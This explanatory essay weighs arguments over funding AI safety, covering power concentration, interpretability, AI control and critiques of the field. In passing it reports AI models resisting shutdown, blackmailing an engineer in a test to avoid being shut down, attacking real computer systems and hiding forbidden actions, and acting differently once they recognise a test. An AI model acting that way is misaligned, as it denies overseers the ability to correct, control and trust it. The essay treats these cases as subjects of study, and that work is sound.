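A small budget is a reason to spend more only if there is something useful to buy and the problem is large enough. The case on those two points is less developed. The profile's writer admits to being moved mostly by common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, and calls this "very woolly". Opposing arguments include the claim that a single dominant power may be the only way to prevent an AI takeover.

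MacAskill also reported a survey from a February meeting called the Existential Security Summit. It asked which problem respondents would assign to a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making tied for third with governance after the arrival of AGI, and biological risk came fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical. The question was also about assigning a person, while most funders allocate money, and the combined ranking does not show how close the top two were. At most, the survey shows that some insiders have changed their priorities.

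The author of the post MacAskill was answering had noticed the same change and was not sure that it was justified. The post is about longtermists, people who give great weight to the very distant future. Ten years ago they talked mostly about extinction. The author finds some good reasons for the shift:

- Alignment looks more promising than it did, because language models turned out to understand human intentions fairly well.
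- AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to see what they could gain from controlling it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt.
- The US federal government has become unusually hostile to safety legislation.

The shift also has causes that don't justify it. Many people who find extinction far-fetched do worry about tyranny, so emphasising tyranny is convenient for a growing coalition.

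The same post contains the best argument for keeping extinction as the top priority. Most of what people do stops mattering within years or centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. Human tyrants also usually have some use for other humans, which an AI with alien goals might not. The author ended up somewhat more inclined than before to prioritise power concentration, but was nervous about having partly deferred to fashion. Some measures help with both dangers, so part of the dispute may not matter to a funder. Whistleblower protections at AI companies, for instance, could help expose a misaligned model or an executive's plan to seize power.

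### Surviving and doing well

MacAskill replies that if AI disempowers humanity, the species still has a more than 50 percent chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80 percent or higher. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough if a few AI systems cared slightly about doing it. Others in the discussion disagreed, and one thought extinction was the most likely outcome. MacAskill also thinks that even an AI that killed everyone would go on to settle other stars. He therefore sees alignment research as affecting who guides the future, which makes it much more like work on power concentration than it first appears.

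He thinks there is less than a 1 percent chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance of one that meaningfully changes how good the long-term future is. He accepts that the second probability is lower if the event's effect must be predictable, but he thinks it is still higher than the first.

William MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures* argues more generally that improving the future deserves attention alongside surviving to see it. The value of the future can be written as the chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future is if people survive. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80 percent and the future would then be 10 percent as good as the best achievable, for a total of 8 percent. Making survival certain would raise the total to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the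 surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. With these invented numbers, there is 36 times as much to gain from improving the future as from ensuring survival.

A funder who agreed would put more into the character of AI systems, their possible rights, and the institutions that will govern a world with AGI, and relatively less into work that only prevents extinction. But the calculation measures the size of each problem, and funders need to know what the next dollar would change. The case for moving the money depends on the premise that people acting now can improve the future in a lasting way. MacAskill's critic doubts this because history is full of failed attempts. AI might make lasting change easier, since a dictator who never died, or whose mind continued as software, would not lose power through old age. But AI will also bring a burst of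 new technology, which has often disrupted those in power.

A related but separate objection is that the money should go to reducing suffering risks. These are possible futures that contain far more suffering than has ever existed, for example because hostile AI systems use torture as a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, prioritizes these risks and supports work on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. The argument rests mainly on the moral view that preventing extreme suffering is more important than adding happiness or making sure that people survive. People can hold this view whatever their estimate of AI risk. One good reply is that the worst futures are improbable and harder to influence than ordinary misalignment, and that ordinary alignment research may prevent many of them anyway. MacAskill's survey did not list suffering risks separately.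 The closest option, the wellbeing and rights of AI systems, came seventh out of nine.

### Interpretability loses its grandest goal

Technical researchers argue about priorities just as much, for example over interpretability. In April 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He was alarmed that companies were building systems whose workings nobody understood, and hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's dangerous tendencies. Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei urged others to invest more in it.

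The next month Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort to reverse-engineer models had produced little of practical use, and that systems this complex may not reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. They preferred that researchers still look inside models, but study broad patterns in their activity instead.

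Nanda's team came to agree with much of this in December 2025. It had spent most of the previous year on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can hopefully interpret. The researchers predicted that a detector built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The components were also no better than a simpler method at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The team decided that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into it. The team now starts from a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. When a Gemini model resisted being shut down, the researchers read its written reasoning, saw that conflicting instructions had confused it, and fixed the behaviour by rewording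 the prompt.

Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Ngo, by contrast, argued that requiring researchers to explain in advance how their work will change the world steers them away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have done so for their theories. Nanda's team granted that he might be right, and some of its members disagreed about how far to go. But it answered that researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. Ngo and Nanda could agree exactly on how likely catastrophe is and still send the next researcher to different projects.

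Anthropic's own interpretability team announced a similar move on 3 December, turning from a full explanation of neural networks toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A full explanation had proved difficult, and there was more to do in the meantime. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people catch less by reading what they write. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

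The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the activity and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Since the second model sees only the description, the description has to contain information about the activity for the reconstruction to work. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's internal activity indicated a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

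Hendrycks has been largely right so far about the grand goal, and Amodei was right that developers would need to see inside their models. Amodei's target for 2027 required reliability, which is still missing, but not a complete explanation of every mechanism.

Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread its early evidence. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of the neurons, or individual units, in a language model. Using better tools on a newer model, he now estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

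Even if he is right, being able to read neurons doesn't necessarily make them useful. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They were more useful for uncovering hidden behaviour in altered models. These results justify keeping some people on the problem, but it is not obvious that they justify the 100 to 200 full-time researchers that Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates it has.

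### Which danger AI control would prevent

The dispute over AI control is mostly about which failure comes first. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, opens *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) with the proponents' own view that developers can control the first AI systems capable of transforming the world without a fundamental breakthrough, even if those systems scheme to get around safety measures. Funders understandably like the idea, since most other plans for handling a misaligned AI require a breakthrough.

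Wentworth thinks it addresses the wrong danger. He expects the early systems to fail by producing "slop", work that looks fine at first glance and is wrong. In his scenario, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, receives a convincing but mistaken answer, and builds the superintelligence, all without any scheming by the AI. He told a sceptical commenter that the same AI could be making real discoveries in other subjects, because mathematics and programming are easy to check. Alignment work is hard to check, so training rewards whatever appeals to the evaluators' biases.

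Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He has made a redirecting criticism himself, having complained about the opportunity cost of interpretability. He thought Wentworth had described the limitations of control reasonably well, but saw no argument for giving it less than, say, 20 percent of safety research. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was robustly good. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their real disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

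Another commenter illustrated the argument with invented numbers. Suppose early AI brings a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence then brings a 99 percent risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 percent. A billion dollars for control halves the early risk, which raises survival to 0.95 percent. A billion for alignment lowers the later risk to 98 percent, which raises survival to 1.8 percent. The commenter concluded that both were excellent investments and that the case against control had failed. But in this example, the billion for alignment raises survival by 18 times as much as the billion for control, so a donor with only one billion should give it to alignment. The example therefore refutes the claim that control is worthless, but it supports Wentworth's view of where the next dollar should go.

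The result depends on how the risk divides between the two stages. One person might put the early risk at 40 percent and the later risk at 10 percent, while another reverses the figures. Both would put the total risk at 46 percent. If a grant could halve either risk, the first person should fund control and the second should fund alignment.

Some of Shlegeris's allies have a better reply than the commenter's arithmetic. They hope control will allow time to develop AI systems that are trustworthy and capable enough to take over safety research, but not yet superintelligent. Critics answer that companies would use the same systems to build superintelligence faster, so safety research would never catch up without some kind of pause. Shlegeris says this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. If he is right,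 control is more useful when policy work succeeds, and a funder who moved all the money to either one would lose some of the benefit.

### Donors who support only one branch

Most of these critics are arguing about what share of the money each kind of work should get. Nanda's team wants some researchers to continue with basic science, and Shlegeris was defending a fifth of the total. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving can respond by adjusting its grants. A donor who funds only interpretability, or only control, will find it harder to know how to act on advice to fund something else in the field.

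A donor who chose her branch of AI safety because it is the one she understands can give to a fund that supports several branches and let its staff choose. But some donors cannot do this. A government programme for alignment research may have no authority to pay for political advocacy, and a bequest may name a single purpose. Such donors cannot fund a better option elsewhere in the field, so they should not require their own grants to match it.

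Suppose a million dollars does 5 units of good in control, 8 in alignment and 3 in global health. A donor to control who can choose freely among the three should move her money to alignment. If her only alternative is global health, she should keep funding control, even if she accepts all of Wentworth's argument. She should withdraw her money from AI safety only if the argument also persuades her that control does less than 3 units of good.

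Whether a donor has redirected or withdrawn her money also depends on where funders draw the boundary of AI safety. If she follows Narayanan and Kapoor and pays to protect hospitals from hackers, she is doing what critics who would redirect the money recommend, but many funders would record the grant as ordinary cybersecurity and conclude that she had left AI safety. Grantees can lose their funding either way. An organisation that does only interpretability doesn't benefit when its money moves to a better branch of the field, unless its staff can move too. Nanda's team thinks that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other safety problems, and both DeepMind and Anthropic kept their teams and gave them different work.

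## The money would do more good outside AI safety

A donor can believe that AI safety work does some good and no harm, and still conclude that the money should go elsewhere. Some donors find the danger too speculative or expect other people to deal with it. Others accept the danger but think the next dollar would do more good in another cause.

### Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wants donors to spend less on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Part of his case is that nobody has shown AI to be such a risk. Many people argue, as Bostrom did, that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful to many agents, but argues that disaster follows only if AI systems want power so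 badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

The usual reply is that training may give AI systems the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that it may, to some degree, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned and still harmless. Many known examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make that kind of mistake. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and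 gave moral reasons.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who shuffle an agent's values among the possible outcomes. Under most shufflings, the agent prefers to stay switched on because that leaves more outcomes open to it. Thorstad replies that the number of such shufflings is little evidence of which values training will produce. He gives the example that he could wrong an old lady crossing the street in many ways, but the number of ways doesn't make him any likelier to do it.

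The conversation with GPT-4o shows that a model can identify the right answer, but not that it will act on it. The Claude models' attacks on real computer systems were far less serious than an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad can still say that nobody has observed ambition on that scale. But the attacks weaken the argument that a model that understands morality will behave well.

Refuting an argument for a high probability of AI catastrophe also does not show that the probability is low. Thorstad concludes only that doubts about speculative threats may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. A donor who wants to leave AI safety on these grounds needs a low estimate of the risk, including the risk from misuse and from a small group seizing power, neither of which requires an AI with goals of its own.

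### How much future a grant can save

Thorstad also questions how much preventing a catastrophe is worth. Some longtermists calculate that reducing existential risk is extremely cheap. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, put the expected cost of early asteroid detection at fourteen cents per life saved, while GiveWell's figure for bednets was about $5,000. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are often far too optimistic, because people who survive one danger still have to survive all the others.

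Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. A civilisation that survives this century can then expect to last 1/r centuries in total, counting this one, so a grant that lowers this century's risk by d adds d/r centuries in expectation. If r is 20 percent, a civilisation that survives this century can expect five centuries in total. Eliminating this century's risk entirely adds exactly one century in expectation, whatever the value of r. People who think the risk is very high and will stay high should therefore expect a shorter future to save than people who think it is low.

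Thorstad applies this to a well-known model of biosecurity spending, in which $250 billion cuts the risk of biological extinction by one percent of its current level. One version of the model gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. When he adds a 20 percent risk per century from all sources and counts only the reduction in this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

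That result doesn't apply directly to AI. In this version of the model, biological extinction has at most a 0.014 percent chance of happening per century, a tiny part of the total risk. If AI accounts for half of the total instead, the same one percent cut for the same $250 billion would cost $50 per year of life, less than the global health figure. Nobody knows whether $250 billion would cut AI risk by one percent or by much more.

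He also thinks that longtermists overestimate how many people will ever live. MacAskill has imagined a future of 50 quadrillion people. Demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. A total that small would greatly reduce the stakes for donors who count future generations, but not for those who count only people alive today.

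The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Even a modest chance of this changes the result. If the chance is 10 percent, and humanity would then last a million years, surviving this century is worth about a thousand centuries instead of five. At 1 percent, it is worth about a hundred. Thorstad told Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that the hypothesis is very convenient for people who want to fund this work. The most popular reason for believing it is that superintelligent AI will protect humanity, which relies on a story of runaway self-improvement that he rejects. But to defeat the reply, he has to be almost certain that the risk won't fall, or show that donors should ignore small chances of enormous futures. He told Haimes he was unsure whether they should.

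### Leaving it to companies, or to later

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four people who were optimistic that AI would be safe by default, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Like Garfinkel, Shah expected developers to notice problems in time to fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against them. He was also less worried than most about a race between developers, because he thought hurrying would gain a developer a little more power at a slightly higher risk of extinction, a bad trade for anyone who understands it. He estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without additional work by longtermists.

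He did not conclude that additional work was pointless. Such work would address the remaining 10 percent, though his summary gives no estimate of how much of it could be removed. His estimate also depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI improved in a sudden jump, he guessed that the chance of doom was 70 percent, though he was very unsure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom AI Impacts also interviewed, thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent and that a concerted effort could bring this down to 5 percent.

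Commercial motives are a good reason to expect companies to fix problems their customers would notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to look for failures that stay hidden until a disaster, or to wait while a rival goes ahead. Anthropic has already dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down. A company also cannot independently review itself, however much it spends. A donor persuaded by Shah might therefore keep funding AI safety but move the money from research that improves products to outside evaluators. To justify moving money out of AI safety, a critic has to show that companies and governments will cover the remaining work too, or that money can't reduce the remaining risk.

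Robin Hanson, an economist and another of the four, thought it was too early to spend much on the problem. He was happy for perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to it, but argued that effort achieves much more once the problem is clear or there is a concrete design to work on, so he would save the resources until then. He also worried that the field's thousands of "fans" would confidently predict doom, turn out to be wrong, and lead everyone to ignore later warnings. Shah agreed with almost all of this, while noting that it was "(kind of) arguing that I shouldn't be doing AI safety research at all".

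Hanson's argument is weaker now, mostly because the facts have changed. He expected powerful AI to take something like centuries, and thought the boom of the time resembled earlier ones that had produced little. Researchers now have concrete designs to study, and commercial products show some of the failures they worry about, such as a model behaving better when it recognises a test. By Hanson's own standard, far more than a hundred people should be working on this. A critic can still argue that today's models are too unlike the dangerous ones for the lessons to apply. That would count against some alignment research, but much less against information security or policy. The critic would also have to explain when the saved money should be spent.

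### Nets, hens and present harms

If another cause does more good per dollar, donors who prefer it don't need any of these arguments. Thorstad told Haimes that effective altruists need a strong case before moving money from well-tested programmes to AI safety. This makes statistical sense, because a funder who picks the grants with the highest estimates tends to pick overestimates, and the errors are largest where evidence is thinnest. Bednet programmes have been tested in trials, while estimates of how much an alignment grant changes the chance of catastrophe are close to guesswork. So a donor should reduce the AI estimate more. How much more is a matter of judgement, and a large enough estimate can still exceed the bednet estimate after a large reduction.

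Thorstad also considers who receives the money. He says that buying nets for people in poor countries spreads wealth, while paying a research lab in California concentrates it. That matters to a donor who cares about inequality, but it doesn't settle which grant does more good. Thorstad discloses that effective altruists mostly funded his postdoctoral job at Oxford, and that he held a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund at the time of the interview.

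Animal welfare can look like an even better use of the money. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that campaigns to make companies treat chickens better affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar. For the $100 that Coefficient will pay for a year of healthy human life, a campaign would affect at least 900 chicken-years, so it does more good if improving one of them is worth more than about a thousandth of a healthy human year. People disagree enormously about how much that improvement is worth, and better evidence about AI will not help them agree. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the stranger argument that biological extinction is the greater concern because an AI that replaced humanity would at least leave something meaningful behind.

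Other critics would spend the money on harms that AI is already causing. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They object to calculations that multiply a guessed probability by countless future lives, because the product outweighs any present concern. They think this gives guesses a false precision and leaves no room for rights, which no benefit elsewhere, however large, should override. They also argue that human rights abuses can weaken democracies until they cannot cooperate against any large threat, and that longtermists neglect this route to disaster. AlgorithmWatch's work includes methods for assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights, tests of chatbots' election information, and investigations of working conditions for people who train AI.

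Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, so they are not arguing that the field should get nothing. Their objection to enormous numbers has little force against a donor who counts only people alive now. Their point about rights is harder to answer with a calculation. Someone who thinks that stopping a present injustice takes priority over reducing a speculative risk can stop funding AI safety without estimating anything. But a donor who wants to compare the two will get little help from AlgorithmWatch.

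The linguist Emily Bender is much more hostile. She wrote *"AI safety" is AI hype* (Bender, 2024) in response to a report commissioned by the US government that recommended, among other things, federal funding for alignment research. She called alignment a "fool's errand" that keeps attention on the technology instead of on how people use it, and on whom. She would rather policymakers dealt with the theft of creative work, the exploitation of workers who clean up AI output, and the environmental cost of large models.

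The best part of her case is that these harms don't depend on any forecast. Her dismissal of the larger danger is weaker. She claims that people fear losing control of AI because they believe models are about to "combust into consciousness". But Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad criticises, has six premises, and none of them mentions consciousness. It is about what systems can do and what they aim at. Someone who wants to defund the field on Bender's grounds would have to show that unconscious systems can't be dangerous in this way, or else compare how much good a dollar does in AI safety and elsewhere.

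### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of AI safety add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It could distract the public, donors or lawmakers, and the evidence differs for each.

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the US and 1,500 in the UK. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how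 likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants still rated as more likely than catastrophe. There was some evidence of distraction in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

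The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. But they didn't measure budgets or legislative time, and five headlines are a poor substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the effect on funding and regulators is still unknown. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

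There are only examples to show whether concern about existential risk draws lawmakers and donors away from AI's present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics. These examples show that present harms still get attention, but not how much they would have got without the concern about existential risk, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI.

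The distraction claim matters less to a donor than its prominence suggests. Coefficient's obvious alternative to AI safety is global health, so cutting its AI safety budget might not help people harmed by biased algorithms. And if grants to reduce present harms do more good per dollar, that is a reason to move the money whether or not AI safety distracts anyone from those harms.

### When enough other people are paying

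A donor can also withdraw without disputing anything about the danger. Christiano thought in 2019 that work on AI risk was very valuable partly because it was so neglected. It is much less neglected now. If each doubling of the field's budget removes the same amount of risk, a common rough assumption, then the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the budget. Funders expect the budget to triple in 2026, which would mean the next dollar does a third as much good. A grant that was twice as good as the donor's best alternative would then be only two-thirds as good, even with no change in the probability of catastrophe.

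This is probably the best reason for an individual donor to leave AI safety, but the arithmetic is less certain than it looks. Better models create new things to study, so the supply of good projects grows too. Much of the 2026 money is only planned. The alternatives are also getting more crowded, as GiveWell's lower bar shows. Haimes replies instead that AI safety funding is tiny next to the roughly $150 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. That comparison indicates the size of the problem, but a donor needs to know how many good projects still lack money.

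How much good extra money does also varies across the field. Alignment research could be crowded while work on extreme concentration of power gets almost no funding, in which case a donor should move within AI safety before leaving it. A small donor should also check who else would fund the same grantee. If Coefficient would have done so anyway, the donor's gift frees Coefficient's money for the weakest grant on its list, and so in effect pays for that grant instead.

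### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Critics sometimes treat a case against one organisation as a case against the whole field. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why he would not recommend donating to the organisation now called MIRI. He thought its plan to build an AI with provably good goals would be extremely dangerous if carried out. He also thought the organisation had overlooked a safer design, an AI that gives advice without acting on it, as a map application does. And he doubted the organisation itself, because it had few impressive endorsements and little evidence that its staff reasoned as well as they believed.

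Karnofsky rejected the reply that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation. But in the same essay he called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively promising area for philanthropy, and said it was on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy. A donor who agreed with him could have saved the money for a better organisation working on the same problem.

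In 2016 Karnofsky, by then leading Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had changed his mind about how important AI risk was. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a major priority. It also gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about MIRI's technical research, and in 2017 granted it another $3.75 million over three years.

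## The work does more harm than good

Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy into AI risk, isn't sure that his own work on it will have helped. He calls AI safety a great cause, but thinks people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and rates the odds as "worse than 51/49". *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) quotes these remarks and lists the main ways AI safety work could backfire. It very tentatively puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60 percent.

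Some people who make this objection fear AI and think that safety research speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Others want the benefits of AI soon, and think safety rules will delay those benefits or give too much power to whoever enforces the rules.

### Training models on human feedback

Among critics who fear AI, the most commonly cited example of harmful safety work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano helped develop the technique at OpenAI as alignment research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Some people in the field concluded that safety researchers had given AI companies what they needed to sell their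 models, and had helped start a race.

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers have to get simple methods working before they can test ambitious ones, and that they learn where a method fails by building it. Some of the ambitious methods use the same techniques. In AI debate, for instance, two systems argue and a person judges between them, so the systems must learn from a small number of expensive human judgements, as in RLHF.

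He also thought the harm was small, because companies could have got most of the commercial benefit by training models to copy good answers, and somebody else would have developed RLHF before long. He guessed, very roughly, that his years at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by a matter of days. He even saw some benefit in revealing early what models can do. If their abilities stay hidden, which researchers call an overhang, people underestimate AI and then face a sudden jump when somebody brings those abilities out.

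In the comments on Christiano's essay, a critic estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. A defender replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The two sides disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The defender guessed that this would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would do more damage than most AI investment because more of it would go directly to building AGI, and also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

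Two versions of an OpenAI model provide some evidence about how much RLHF itself contributed. The earlier one learned from highly rated answers, and the later one used RLHF. The defender thought the later version was only modestly better, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at conversation than the earlier model. But the versions may also have differed in other ways. The critic preferred to cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so aggressively in early 2023 that the critic thought it had no commercial future. If Microsoft trained it without RLHF, as one outsider guessed, then RLHF mattered a lot.

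*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) replies directly to Christiano and rejects the assumption that someone else would soon have done the same work. For a few years, for example, only a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. Companies began training models to do this only after the trick became widely known. Publishing it sooner would have made models more capable sooner, which also counts against uncovering hidden abilities early. The essay adds that money and prestige already reward faster progress, and that any one group can speed up AI without asking the others. It concludes that researchers should demand an overwhelming case before doing so in the name of safety.

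The essay's weakest argument is that progress compounds, so a small push now brings catastrophe forward by a lot. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year, and a discovery makes it 1 percent more capable today. It will then be 1 percent more capable at every later date, and will reach every later milestone about five days early. Those five days are the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The head start stays the same whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

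A discovery can also speed up AI development by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away. The harm from RLHF therefore depends mostly on how investors and rival companies reacted to ChatGPT, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without it. RLHF seems more likely to have sped up development by weeks than by years, because Google had already trained a large language model of its own and OpenAI was about to release a stronger one. Even a few weeks is a real harm if AI is as dangerous as these critics think, and the safety benefit has to outweigh it.

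Safety research could also do harm by making a system just safe enough to release. Suppose a company will release any system with less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its newest system has a 15 percent chance, so the company holds it back. A grant then pays for research that lowers the chance to 9 percent, the company releases the system, and the world faces a 9 percent risk that it would otherwise have avoided. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises a similar worry. Selfish developers who value their own survival should still accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk.

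The example assumes that the company would really wait. The research reduces the overall risk if there is more than a 60 percent chance that the company would have released the system at a 15 percent risk anyway. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down suggests that this chance is high, at least while rivals keep going.

This objection applies mainly to research that makes AI products better. According to the list, people used to raise it about RLHF and now raise it about interpretability and evaluations. It is much weaker against information security, or against policy work that doesn't help anyone build a better model. A donor who fully accepts it can therefore move the money to other work within AI safety.

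### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

According to the list, the founding of these companies is the most infamous example of safety work speeding AI up, and AI safety activity contributed to all three to varying extents. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference run by the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a way to make sure AI benefits everyone, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first big investment round.

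Only the $30 million for OpenAI was a philanthropic grant, and OpenAI already had rich backers. DeepMind's founders were determined to build AGI and might well have found another investor. Anthropic is the hardest case for the field, because concern about safety was a large part of why its founders started it. The list's author is no longer very worried that safety-minded developers will fall behind, because Anthropic has taken the lead. But to someone who thinks the race is the main danger, that lead makes the charge more serious, because people who feared AI helped create the company that is now ahead.

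Defenders can reply that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that it is better if some leading developers take the danger seriously. Anthropic and DeepMind have done much of the best interpretability research, and shares in Anthropic may pay for much future safety work. But whether the reply is right depends on what the other companies would have done without them, which is very hard to know.

The history gives donors reason to be cautious mainly about funding AI developers, whether through grants or investments, and about capacity building, because a programme that trains talented people for safety work will also train some who go on to make AI more powerful. A grant to a group that drafts legislation, or to a university laboratory that tests models, is unlikely to lead to another company like Anthropic.

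### False reassurance

Safety work can also do harm by making people think AI is safer than it is. Critics call this "safety-washing" when a company uses weak research to make a dangerous product look responsible, but honest research can have the same effect.

In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, placed in a fictional office, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released that October, has scored zero on the test. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem.

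*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains why a score of zero can mislead. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The researchers warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

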